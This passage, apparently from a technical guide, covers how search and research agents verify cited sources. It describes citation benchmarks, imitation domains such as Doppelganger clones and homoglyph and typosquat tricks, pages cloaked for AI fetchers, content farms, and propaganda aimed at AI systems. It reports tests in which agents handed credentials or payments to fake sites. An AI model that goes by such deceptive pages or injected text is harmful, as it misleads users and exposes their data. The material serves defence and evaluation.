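The researchers report an accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems. In their detailed results, GPT-5's deep research mode scored 79.1%, Perplexity's 58.0% and Gemini's 50.3%, although the text gives Gemini's score as 40.3%. GPT-5 in ordinary search mode scored 31.4%, below the stated range. The judge's verdicts correlated with human labels at only 0.62 on 100 test cases, so small differences between systems mean little.

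Venkit and colleagues also excluded about 15% of addresses because the pages failed to load, reasoning that users probably couldn't open them either. But this means a system isn't penalized for inventing an address that returns an error.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, has 100 tasks drawn from real requests to Perplexity's deep research product. Experts wrote roughly 39 criteria for each task, about five of which concern citations to primary sources. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The published grading procedure does not include opening the cited pages, so an answer could probably earn credit for naming the right document but giving the wrong URL.

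Citation scores in DRACO ranged from 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search to 65% for Perplexity's system running on Claude Opus 4.6. Scores depend heavily on the judge. The same Perplexity system had an overall score of 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The four best systems kept their order under all three judges, but some lower-ranked systems changed places.

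| Benchmark or study | What the judge compares | Does it test whether the source exists? |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* | Statement and page text | Not separately |
| *DeepTRACE* | Statement and page text | No, it drops pages that fail to load |
| *DRACO* | Answer and experts' criteria | No |
| Onweller and colleagues | Claim and page text | Partly, by testing whether the link returns content |
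| *OpenBioRQ* | Claim, title and abstract | Yes, for identifiers |

Only Jeong's audit separates missing records from failed requests, which it can do because its citations carry identifiers that can be looked up in a registry.

The newest models with citation scores in these studies are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jeong ran the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the benchmark's questions but audited only the three open-weight models' citations. Several publications from late 2026 measure other qualities. *Dr.Credit* (2026) reports DeepResearch Bench results for writing and analysis quality but not for citations, and *DRBench Pro* (2026) mainly scores how much of a subject a report covers. There is therefore still little data on how often the models of late 2026 cite real documents that don't support their claims.

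## Websites that imitate a trusted publisher

A page on an imitation site can pass every check described so far. The address works, the page loads in full, and the text supports the claim because the site's creator wrote it to do so. The agent also has to find out who controls the address, and it can't learn this from the page, since anyone can copy a logo, a layout or a byline.

### Reading an address

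Who controls a web address depends on the right-hand end of its host name, although people read the address from left to right. In https://who.int.health-advice.example/vaccines, the host is who.int.health-advice.example. Its last part, "example", is a top-level domain, like "com" or "org". Somebody registered the name "health-advice" under it, so health-advice.example is the registrable domain, the part that one person or organisation registers and controls. That owner can put any words in front of it, including "who.int". The World Health Organization (WHO) controls only its own registrable domain, who.int, and hosts that end in .who.int, such as www.who.int.

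The registrable domain can be longer than the last two parts of a host name. Many British organisations register names under co.uk, so foo.bar.example.co.uk has the registrable domain example.co.uk. Mozilla's *Public Suffix List* collects the endings under which people can register names directly, from com to pvt.k12.ma.us. A list is necessary because, as Mozilla explains, no algorithm can work out where registration happens. A program finds the longest ending on the list that matches the host, then adds the part before it. *What Is a Public Suffix?*, a documentation page from the security company Stairwell, gives the example of www.paul-service.appspot.com. Google rents out space under appspot.com and the list includes that ending, so the registrable domain is paul-service.appspot.com, which a customer controls.

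The list doesn't help when unrelated users publish under a shared domain. The security company Netcraft found that the AI search engine Perplexity, when asked where to log in to the bank Wells Fargo, listed a fake login page first (Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, 2025). The page was at sites.google.com/view/wells-fargologins/home, whose registrable domain, google.com, is genuine. On Google Sites, GitHub and similar platforms, an agent has to check the account as well as the domain.

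Other deceptive URLs put the trusted name outside the host, where a hasty reader may mistake it for the site's address. In https://who.int@health-advice.example, the text between https:// and the @ sign is a user name, and the host is health-advice.example. The trusted address can also appear in the path, as in https://malicious-page.com/redirection-to/https://trusted-page.com/, which follows an example in *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026). Link shorteners hide the destination, so the agent should follow redirects before it checks the address.

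### How imitations are made

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on imitation login pages for fictional companies. The first three rows of this table use addresses from that paper, and the other two are further examples.

| Method | Genuine domain | Imitation | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | meridian-revenue.example | meridian-reenue.example | One character differs |
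| Different ending | kestrel-credit.example | kestrel-credit.invalid | The same name is under another ending |
| Trusted name in front | orchard-market.example | orchard-market.example.sso-gateway.test | The registrable domain is sso-gateway.test |
| Added word | kestrel-credit.example | kestrel-credit-news.example | The domain contains a known name |
| Similar-looking character | apple.com | xn--pple-43d.com | The first letter is Cyrillic |

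A domain name containing Cyrillic letters can look like "apple.com" in software that displays those letters. The domain system stores names with non-Latin letters in an encoded form that begins with "xn--". In 2017 the researcher Xudong Zheng registered a domain written entirely in Cyrillic letters, and Chrome and Firefox displayed it as apple.com.

*Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) cites earlier research in which nearly 60% of abusive domains that add words to a brand's name lasted more than 1,000 days.

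The best-known campaign against news publishers is Doppelganger, a Russian operation that the Brussels non-profit EU DisinfoLab and the Swedish foundation Qurium exposed in September 2022. The operators had copied the site designs of at least 17 media organisations, including *Bild*, *The Guardian* and the Italian news agency ANSA, and added invented articles. They registered each site's name under a different ending. The clone of *Der Spiegel*, which publishes at spiegel.de, was at spiegel.ltd. In September 2024 the US Department of Justice seized 32 domains it linked to the campaign, including washingtonpost.pm. Other links on a cloned page could lead to the real newspaper's site, so an agent that followed them to confirm the publisher could have wrongly concluded that the page was authentic.

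Someone can also take over a publisher's domain after it lapses. The women's website The Hairpin closed in 2018, and a Serbian entrepreneur later acquired its domain and filled it with machine-written articles. The name and address stayed the same, so checking their spelling would not have revealed the change.

Links on trusted pages can also lead to imitation sites. IBM's *Spooky action* explains that a misspelt link on a popular site may point to a domain that nobody owns, which an attacker can buy and use to host a copy of the real site.

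### Checking a domain

An agent can check the publisher behind an address in six steps.

1. **Extract the registrable domain.** Follow redirects, drop everything up to an @ sign, and apply the Public Suffix List.
2. **Convert similar-looking characters to a common form.** Decode any name that begins with "xn--". Then use the table of confusable characters from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the international character standard. The table maps the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin one, and also treats "m" and "rn" as equivalent.
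3. **Compare the result with known names.** Look for a small edit distance, for a known name inside a longer one, and for the same name under another ending.
4. **Find the organisation's official domain by an independent route**, meaning one that doesn't start from the suspect page. Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's fact boxes, records official websites, and government registers and the organisation's printed documents often do too.
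5. **Look for the document on the official domain.** A search limited to spiegel.de would not have found the invented articles on spiegel.ltd.
6. **Look up the registration date and the archive history.** These help most when the first five steps leave the matter open.

Step 3 needs more than one comparison. "Meridian-reenue" is one insertion away from "meridian-revenue", which has 16 characters, so the similarity score used earlier for titles is 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94. But "kestrel-credit-news" has five more characters than "kestrel-credit" and scores only 1 − 5/19 ≈ 0.74, so a threshold of 0.9 would miss it. Searching for the known name inside the longer one catches it. Short names can instead cause false matches, since the genuine broadcasters BBC, NBC, ABC and CBC differ from each other by only one letter. A one-letter difference is therefore much weaker evidence of imitation for a three-letter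 name than for a sixteen-letter one.

The deep research agent in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) checks every reference for @ signs, link shorteners, hyphenated lookalikes and hosts that don't resolve. A reference that fails a check gets a very low credibility score but stays available. That seems right for step 3, which produces suspicions, but too lenient once step 4 has shown that the domain belongs to someone other than the publisher.

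### Why the official domain should not come from memory

Asking the model is the quickest way to do step 4, but it can return the wrong domain. Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, in ordinary language, where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

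The 34% is a share of distinct domains, not of answers, so the model may have been wrong a good deal less often than the third of the time that Netcraft describes. For example, a model that gave the right address nine times and an invented one once would be wrong in 10% of its answers, but 50% of its distinct domains would be wrong. The invented domains are still dangerous, because an attacker can register one and wait for users to be sent there.

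For *Phantom Squatting* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for domain names that attackers might register in this way. Two small models from 2025 answered 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and produced 2.1 million addresses. About 250,000 of the invented domains were still unregistered. In one case, an attacker registered a domain that the team had flagged 23 days earlier and used it for a phishing kit, a ready-made set of fake login pages. The prompts were designed to make the models invent addresses, so these figures don't show how often models do so in ordinary use. The case also doesn't show that the attacker got the name from a model, since a person could think of a plausible name too. It does show that a fabricated address may stop returning an error, and a link checker will then label it "live".

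Mashood and Nabeel tested whether four models could tell a brand's own domains from imitations, using 36 brands that phishing attacks often target and up to 50 domains of each kind per brand. Without tools, the models almost always answered that the domain did not belong to the brand, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 11% of the genuine domains. With web search and registration data lookups, it recognised 80% (1,203 of 1,498) and wrongly accepted only one of 1,795 others. Web search alone did not help, partly because the search tool often failed.

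These results overstate the usefulness of registration data. The researchers had used the same kind of data to decide which domains were genuine, so a model that looked it up was seeing part of the evidence behind the correct answer. Many owners also hide their details behind a privacy service. The finding that models cannot judge ownership from the name alone is more reliable. In one example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a Llama 3.3 model mistook witneygazette.com for a local English newspaper because of its name.

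*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a fake store for the supermarket chain ALDI that shoppers reached through the top sponsored result on Google. When an agent looks for an official site, it should ignore advertisements and prefer an address that two different routes lead to.

### Registration date and archive history

Registries publish domain registration dates through a public lookup service called RDAP (its older equivalent is WHOIS). A domain registered a few weeks ago under the name of a century-old newspaper is very probably an imitation. A recent date means little for a site that isn't presented as long-established, because every legitimate new site has one.

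An old registration date doesn't prove that a site is authentic, because a domain name normally keeps its original date if a dealer auctions it before it lapses. The date resets if the name lapses completely and someone registers it again. The site's archive history is more useful. An agent can open one snapshot per year and look for a gap, a change of subject or a new publisher's name.

The program running the agent should calculate the domain's age. *ReDence* (2026) reports that ScamFerret, another fraud-detection tool based on a language model, found that a domain was registered in May 2026 but dismissed the date as being in "the future". *ReDence* treated the same date as a possible but inconclusive sign of risk and correctly classified the site as a scam.

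### What a certificate proves

A browser shows a connection as secure if the site has a valid certificate. A certificate authority, which is a company or non-profit, issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Typically the applicant puts a particular file on the site or a particular record in the domain's settings. Some authorities do this automatically and for free.

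A certificate proves that a website's server is run by someone who controls its domain, and it lets the client and server encrypt their traffic. It does not establish who the domain's owner is, whether the owner is honest, or whether anything on the page is true. For example, the owner of health-advice.example can get a valid certificate for who.int.health-advice.example within minutes. Some certificates include a company name that the certificate authority has checked, but browsers no longer display it prominently, and a fetch tool usually passes only the page's text to the model.

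Certificates are more useful as a historical record. Chrome and Safari reject a new certificate unless the authority has entered it in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. Nobody can remove an entry without being detected, and free search sites such as crt.sh list the certificates for any domain with their dates. An agent can see when a site first had a certificate and which other domain names appear on it. Organisations watch the logs for new domains that resemble their own.

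Certificate logs include the certificates of impostor sites as well as legitimate ones. Mashood and Nabeel searched the logs for names that matched a brand, but accepted a new domain only after checking its registration data. They also describe attackers who put a brand name in front of their own domain, as in google.evil.com, so that "google" appears in a valid certificate.

### Signed content

Content credentials attach proof of origin to the content itself. The standard was developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When a publisher exports a photo, for example, its software computes a digital fingerprint of the file, adds a record of who made or edited it, and signs both with the publisher's private key. To check the photo, a program recomputes the fingerprint, verifies the signature and looks up the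 signer's certificate in a list of trusted issuers. If anyone changed the photo after signing, the fingerprints differ.

A valid credential shows who signed a file and that it hasn't changed since, but a publisher can still sign a false caption. A missing credential is almost no evidence that a file is fake, because most files have never had one and many platforms remove it on upload. News organisations have mostly used credentials in trials and for selected pictures and video. In 2024 the BBC began attaching them to some material that its verification team had examined. An agent that cites articles will rarely find one, so the official domain remains the main evidence of who published a text.

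### Sites that show agents a different page

Even a genuine site can show an agent different content from what people see, a practice known as cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists the usual ways of recognising an automated visitor: the name it declares in its request, its network address, and whether it runs scripts. Doppelganger used a variant based on location, showing a harmless page to visitors outside the target country. An agent running in an American data centre could have fetched such an address and found nothing wrong.

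Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how popular sites treat agents. In October 2026 they requested pages from the 10,000 most popular domains and got usable results for 4,705 distinct sites. The requests were identical except for the name each one declared. They compared each response with what Chrome received at nearly the same moment.

| Declared name | Sites that refused | Sites that sent a different page |
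|---|---|---|
| Chrome, fetched again as a control | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

The main difference is that some sites refuse requests, and much of this refusal seems aimed at impostors. The researchers' own requests only claimed to come from Claude. They then requested 180 of the refused pages through Anthropic's real fetch tool, which uses published network addresses, and it retrieved 77% of them.

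Most altered pages are harmless, such as a simpler version served to any visitor that isn't a browser. The share of sites that served altered pages was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points higher for visitors identifying as AI systems than for an unknown bot. Chen and colleagues read the suspicious passages by hand and found four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one had a preamble for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, served every AI visitor a page with a bank's sponsored text, and served people and Google's search crawler the page without it. A citation to that page could look sound to an agent, but a reader who followed it would not find the sponsored text.

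Cloaking may be more common than this, because the sample consists of popular sites, which have more to lose than short-lived imitations do. A site that checks network addresses as well as names would also have treated the researchers' requests as ordinary ones, so the study would have missed its cloaking.

The defence is to fetch the page with two clients and compare. A single comparison isn't enough, because headlines and advertisements change between any two visits. Chen and colleagues found that an uncalibrated comparison flagged 7.2% of sites by chance. They fetched each page three times as Chrome, measured how much it varied, and counted only larger differences. This brought false alarms down to 0.9% of sites, and on test pages the method still recovered 97% of the changes that the researchers had planted. A simplified version for one citation has three steps:

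1. Fetch the page under the agent's own name.
2. Fetch it twice with an ordinary browser, preferably from a different network.
3. Treat the passage behind the citation as unconfirmed if it appears in the agent's copy and in neither browser copy.

When a second client isn't available, an agent can compare the page with an archive snapshot, which may show that the passage is new. The snapshot isn't conclusive, because a site can also recognise the archive's crawler as an automated visitor.

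### Tests of agents on imitation sites

Several groups have tested whether models notice an imitation without being told to look. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61,845 addresses of real malicious sites, disguised with reassuring words before the domain, in the path or after the path. The models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of them. In the scenario about daily news, GPT-4o accepted 69%. The researchers rewrote disguises that rarely worked, so the acceptance rates are for attacks refined to succeed. The models are also old, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3.1.

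Ahmed and colleagues tested whether newer models would submit a user's details to an imitation website. The user gave the agent an address and asked it to sign in to a named service. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent submitted the details, averaged over four kinds of safety instruction.

| Model | Misspelt name | Different ending | Trusted name in front | Similar-looking character |
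|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 34% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 44% | 22% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 19% | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38% | 41% | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 44% | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 75% | 66% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 75% | 81% | 44% |

Changing the domain ending fooled the Claude and Gemini models more often than the other three methods did. This is partly because the companies in the test are fictional, so a model has no information about which ending is correct for kestrel-credit. But the Doppelganger operators used this method, and a model may have no more information about a small local newspaper's domain than it had here.

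Telling the agent the official domain and instructing it to check the page's domain against it helped a great deal. Across all types of deception, the share of cases in which the agent gave away details fell from 47% to 12% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 83% to 20% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models also refused fewer genuine pages. In 12.5% of the imitation cases, the page used the correct host over an unencrypted connection, which a domain comparison cannot catch. Almost exactly that share remained for Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, so those two models probably made very few mistakes about the domain itself. Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 84% to 72%, which is a reason to let a program make the comparison.

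*ScamWorld* tests agents on rebuilt copies of 363 scam sites that victims and authorities had reported. On sites that impersonated a brand or an authority, the six models went ahead with a payment or similar step in 10% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 23% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of cases. The models relied little on the web address. Hiding it raised the share of deceived agents by only two percentage points, and 3.2% of the responses that detected a scam cited the address alone. When Wu and colleagues expressly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts. An agent that stays on the site can't independently find the official domain.

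When asked directly whether a site was legitimate, the models identified 97% of the fraudulent ones, but during ordinary tasks they stopped and warned the user in 75% of cases. Adding a one-sentence warning to the user's request that some websites may be scams raised detection by 25 points in the three models that Wu and colleagues tested, and lowered completion of tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points. So it is worth making the legitimacy check an explicit step.

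Both benchmarks measure payments and passwords, not citations. An agent may be less careful about citing a page than about paying on it, since a citation seems harmless. Models also give weight to a publisher's name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of equivalent news stories labelled with different outlets, and several models consistently preferred particular outlets. Many of the models ranked outlets similarly by name and by web address when the two looked alike. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this.

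### Genuine sites that look like imitations

The checks also flag many honest sites. Mashood and Nabeel note that google2.com and google-web.com belong to Google, which is an example of companies buying likely imitations to keep them from attackers. Companies also register new domains for products, as with microsoft365.com. Other common cases are:

- **Subsidiaries and regional offices.** The Pan American Health Organization is WHO's regional office for the Americas, and its site is paho.org, which doesn't contain "who" at all.
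- **Campaign and event sites.** A ministry or charity may register a separate domain for one project, often through an outside agency, so the registration is recent and in another name.
- **Syndication.** Newspapers legally republish articles from news agencies, so the same text appears under the agency's name on hundreds of other domains. The agent should cite the agency's own page if it can find one, and otherwise name both.
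- **Moves.** *The Guardian* moved from guardian.co.uk to theguardian.com in 2013, and a list of official domains made before then would reject the current one.

False alarms will outnumber real imitations in most searches. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that 0.36% of 125,555 domains returned by ordinary and AI search engines were labeled malicious. Malicious sites aren't necessarily imitations, but the figure gives an idea of scale. If imitations were equally common, only about 3% of the sites flagged by a checker that is right 90% of the time would be imitations. Checks of references in arXiv papers have the same problem.

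A link from the organisation's official domain to the flagged site usually shows that the site is genuine. If a page on who.int links to paho.org as a regional office, the agent can accept paho.org. The link has to come from the official domain, because any impostor can link to who.int. The agent should also compare the linked address with the flagged one character by character, in case the official page links to a slightly different name.

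## Machine-generated content farms

A content farm is a site that mass-produces low-value pages to attract search traffic. It can publish under its own name, without imitating another site, and still be full of articles that no editor has read. Companies once used cheap freelance writers for this, but most farms now use language models. The best-known tracker belongs to NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, gives four conditions that a site must meet for NewsGuard to list it as an AI content farm: a model produces much of the content, people exercise little oversight, an average reader could assume that journalists wrote it, and the site doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI. A newspaper whose editors check machine-written drafts does not meet these conditions.

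### The business

Many content farms earn money from programmatic advertising, in which automated systems place advertisements on pages with little regard for quality. If a model costs roughly $1 per million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes), rewriting a 600-word article takes about 1,600 tokens and costs $0.0016. If advertisers pay $2 per thousand page views, a single view earns $0.002, which covers that cost. The operator can therefore profit from publishing many articles without needing any particular one to succeed, and has no financial reason to check them.

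In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship over the half-time performer. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl, but the story carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other large brands, according to NewsGuard (2026).

Other farms rewrite real news articles. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 French-language news sites made with generative AI. They translate or paraphrase other outlets' articles to rank in AI search and in Google Discover, which recommends articles to phone users. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, as Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*.

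Some operators want influence more than advertising money. NewsGuard has linked 358 farms to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites resemble local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) argues that such sites are unlikely to sway many readers, because improving their articles and design takes human work and brings diminishing returns. That may be true of human readers, but an agent doesn't see the design and may cite a page that few people would have found.

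### How the pages reach an agent

An agent sees a farm's page because a search engine ranked it well, and different products use different engines. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Claude searches with Brave and Gemini with Google's index, while OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google. A farm that one engine filters out may still appear in another's results.

Good sources are also harder for agents to open. In 2024 NewsGuard found that 67% of top news sites asked AI chatbots' crawlers not to access them, and many put their articles behind a paywall. Content farm operators want as many visitors as possible, so an agent that can't open the original article can sometimes still open a machine-written paraphrase of it.

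An agent's answer can become a source for other agents. A content farm's program picks a popular search term, has a model with a search tool write an article on it, and publishes the result. Once a search engine indexes the page, another agent can retrieve it and cite it for a mistake the first model made. Something close to this already happens with factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool". Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found 28 of its machine-written pages among the citations of four AI search engines.

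### How common they are

O'Connor (2024) reports in *Watch Out* that NewsGuard counted 49 AI-written news sites in 2023 and 1,121 in November 2024. The count was 3,006 in March 2026, when the company estimated growth at 300 to 500 sites a month. By about September it was 3,749, an increase of about 120 a month. Either growth slowed or NewsGuard's reviewers, who confirm each site by hand, fell behind. Manach's count for French alone is four times as large, so a site's absence from NewsGuard's list is weak evidence that people wrote it.

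Content farms' share of search results matters more to a browsing agent than the number of such sites. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 8,933 top-ranked results for realistic user questions. A language model flagged 380 (4.3%) as content farms or similar sites, with shallow text, heavy advertising or no verifiable sources. If such pages were spread randomly across searches, a search with ten results would include at least one 36% of the time (1 − 0.957^10). They probably cluster on subjects that few good sites cover, so most searches would return none and some would return several.

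Dong and colleagues tested whether bad search results change a model's answers by asking Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,000 health questions with and without search. Search changed the yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. They chose obscure questions without settled answers, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably lower.

The researchers also inserted one unreliable page into genuine search results in each of 300 test cases and tried 17 models from 2025. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer in up to 90.5% of cases when it received a single set of results and could not search again. Reasoning models and agents that made good use of further searches did better, but a warning in the prompt helped little. These rates overstate the everyday risk because the researchers kept only cases in which the page had already misled a test agent.

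Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how much machine-written text AI search engines cite. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text they extracted from 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a detector of machine-written text. Pangram flagged 3,056 pages, or 16%. The researchers report shares of 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These four figures appear to be shares of nearly all cited pages, including many whose text the researchers couldn't extract, so the shares among readable pages would be higher.

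Much of this material did not come from content farms. Some of the flagged pages were from Reddit, the *Times of India* and PubMed Central. Of the 1,754 domains with a flagged page, two thirds had only one.

### Propaganda aimed at AI systems

The Pravda network is a Moscow-based group of about 150 sites that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the network aims more to dominate search results and influence AI models than to reach people, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's claims a third of the time.

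Later studies found much less repetition of disinformation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Greene and Shapiro ran a far larger test for *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), with 6,000 questions about Ukraine, five models and nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda. They attribute the earlier high figures mainly to small sets of questions.

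Results also depend on the questions asked. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers only data voids, which are subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. That count includes careful answers, such as Claude's response when asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated and Mistral 20%, so about 28% of all Claude's answers and 57% of Mistral's passed on a claim unchallenged.

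How often AI assistants cite state-linked sources also depends on language. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of these citations. Most were to overt state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as state sources, though the answers were generally factual. An agent that checks only for covert networks would miss nearly all of these citations.

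In American politics, content farms can look like local newspapers. When NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races in October 2026, 19 of the answers, about half, cited a network of such sites. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes one of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about the same Democratic candidate. NPR couldn't find out who ran the network. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the network, which suggests that better filtering is possible.

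NewsGuard ran a similar audit of seven chatbots in September. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers cited a partisan site that resembled local news, and that only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

### News-USA Today

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wrote about a site called News-USA Today. Within two months the site had quoted five EFF experts who don't exist: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. EFF tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. On June 9 the site published another article, quoting EFF's "Executive Director Jared Cohen", who doesn't exist either.

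The site's description of itself contains no warning signs. It promises factual reporting "grounded in verifiable sources and public documents" and a clear separation between news and sponsored content, but a model can write such a description as easily as it writes the articles.

An agent can expose the site by looking for each name among the staff on EFF's own website. One missing name would prove little, because people change jobs and staff lists fall out of date, but five in two months is hard to explain innocently. The name given for the executive director settles the matter, because an organisation has only one and publicly identifies that person.

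The articles' subjects are another clue. Techdirt republished EFF's post with links to the articles. Judging by their URLs, one is about an Alabama family whose son is missing in Japan, and another is about a fan's 3D model of a video game character. A digital rights expert would have little reason to comment on either. EFF left open whether a model or a person had invented the experts, but the answer doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to cite the site.

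### What the site-level signals are worth

Published error rates for the usual signs of a content farm are scarce, so an agent has to judge their worth from cases.

| Signal | How an agent can check it | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted people | Look them up on their employer's site | High, and quick to check |
| Authors | Look for work that they published elsewhere before the site existed | High if several leave no trace |
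| Publishing rate | Count dated articles in the site's feed and divide by the number of authors | High if one person publishes dozens a day, low for the total |
| Original reporting | Search for distinctive sentences, and look for documents or interviews that no other site has | Fairly high, if the people and documents are real |
| Outgoing links | Follow the links to see whether they lead to the evidence or only to sister sites | Moderate, and may lead to a better source |
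| Ownership | Look up the named company and its other sites | Moderate if the company is traceable, very low for an "About" page alone |
| Corrections | Look for dated corrections to particular articles | Moderate if present, low if absent |
| Topic spread | Compare the range of subjects with the size of the staff | Low alone, since newspapers cover everything |
| Domain history | Compare archive snapshots from different years | High if the owner or subject changed abruptly |

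An agent should divide a site's publishing rate by its number of named authors, because a news agency also publishes hundreds of articles a day. If a site with four named authors publishes 60 articles a day, each author supposedly writes 15. Topic spread can mislead because a suspect site may cover too few topics rather than too many, as the Kalamazoo Beacon did by covering only one candidate.

Checking an author involves more than finding a profile. Press Gazette reports that an editor became suspicious of a contributor, whose column had seemed ordinary, when the name on an invoice didn't match. The social media links in the writer's emails were dead or had never existed, and the headshot was machine-generated.

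Ownership matters because a well-known site can be sold. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and turned them into AI-powered content mills, then stopped publishing in September 2026 after an investigation by the technology site Futurism. The sites' old domains and years of genuine articles would have made them seem more credible. An agent can learn more from Futurism's list of the sites it linked to the company, *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Dupré, 2026), than from any one site's appearance.

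No single signal except an invented person is likely to establish that a site is a content farm. Suppose that 4.3% of results are farms, and that a signal appears on 80% of farms and 10% of honest sites. By the formula used earlier for flagged references, only 26% of the sites with the signal are farms. With a second, independent signal of the same strength, the figure rises to 74%. Real signals are not fully independent, however. A hobbyist's careful blog may have no named author, no ownership page and no corrections, all because one person runs it for fun.

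### Lists and ratings

An agent can also rely on other people's judgement of a site. NewsGuard scores news sources on a 100-point scale and licenses the scores to AI companies. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article in a conservative American outlet, Sibarium (2026) objects that the scores rank Chinese propaganda above many American news sources. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in its audits, since they show a need for the product it sells. A low score is a good reason to look closer at a site, and the reasons for the score are more useful than the number.

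Rating companies' limited coverage is a bigger limitation. The four engines that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested cited 7,675 domains, and 59% of these appeared only once. Many are small specialist sites that no rating company is likely to have reviewed.

Blocking listed sites may not remove their claims either. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) promotes filters that "completely" clean affected models. GDI tested Claude without and with an exclusion list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim was about the same (10 and 13 of 34). Sites outside the list had presumably repeated the claims, though the test was small.

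### Detectors of machine-written text

A detector is a program trained on human and machine text to estimate which kind a new text resembles. Before their audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. Neither misclassified any of the 200 human texts from before 2022 or the 200 texts the researchers had generated with GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

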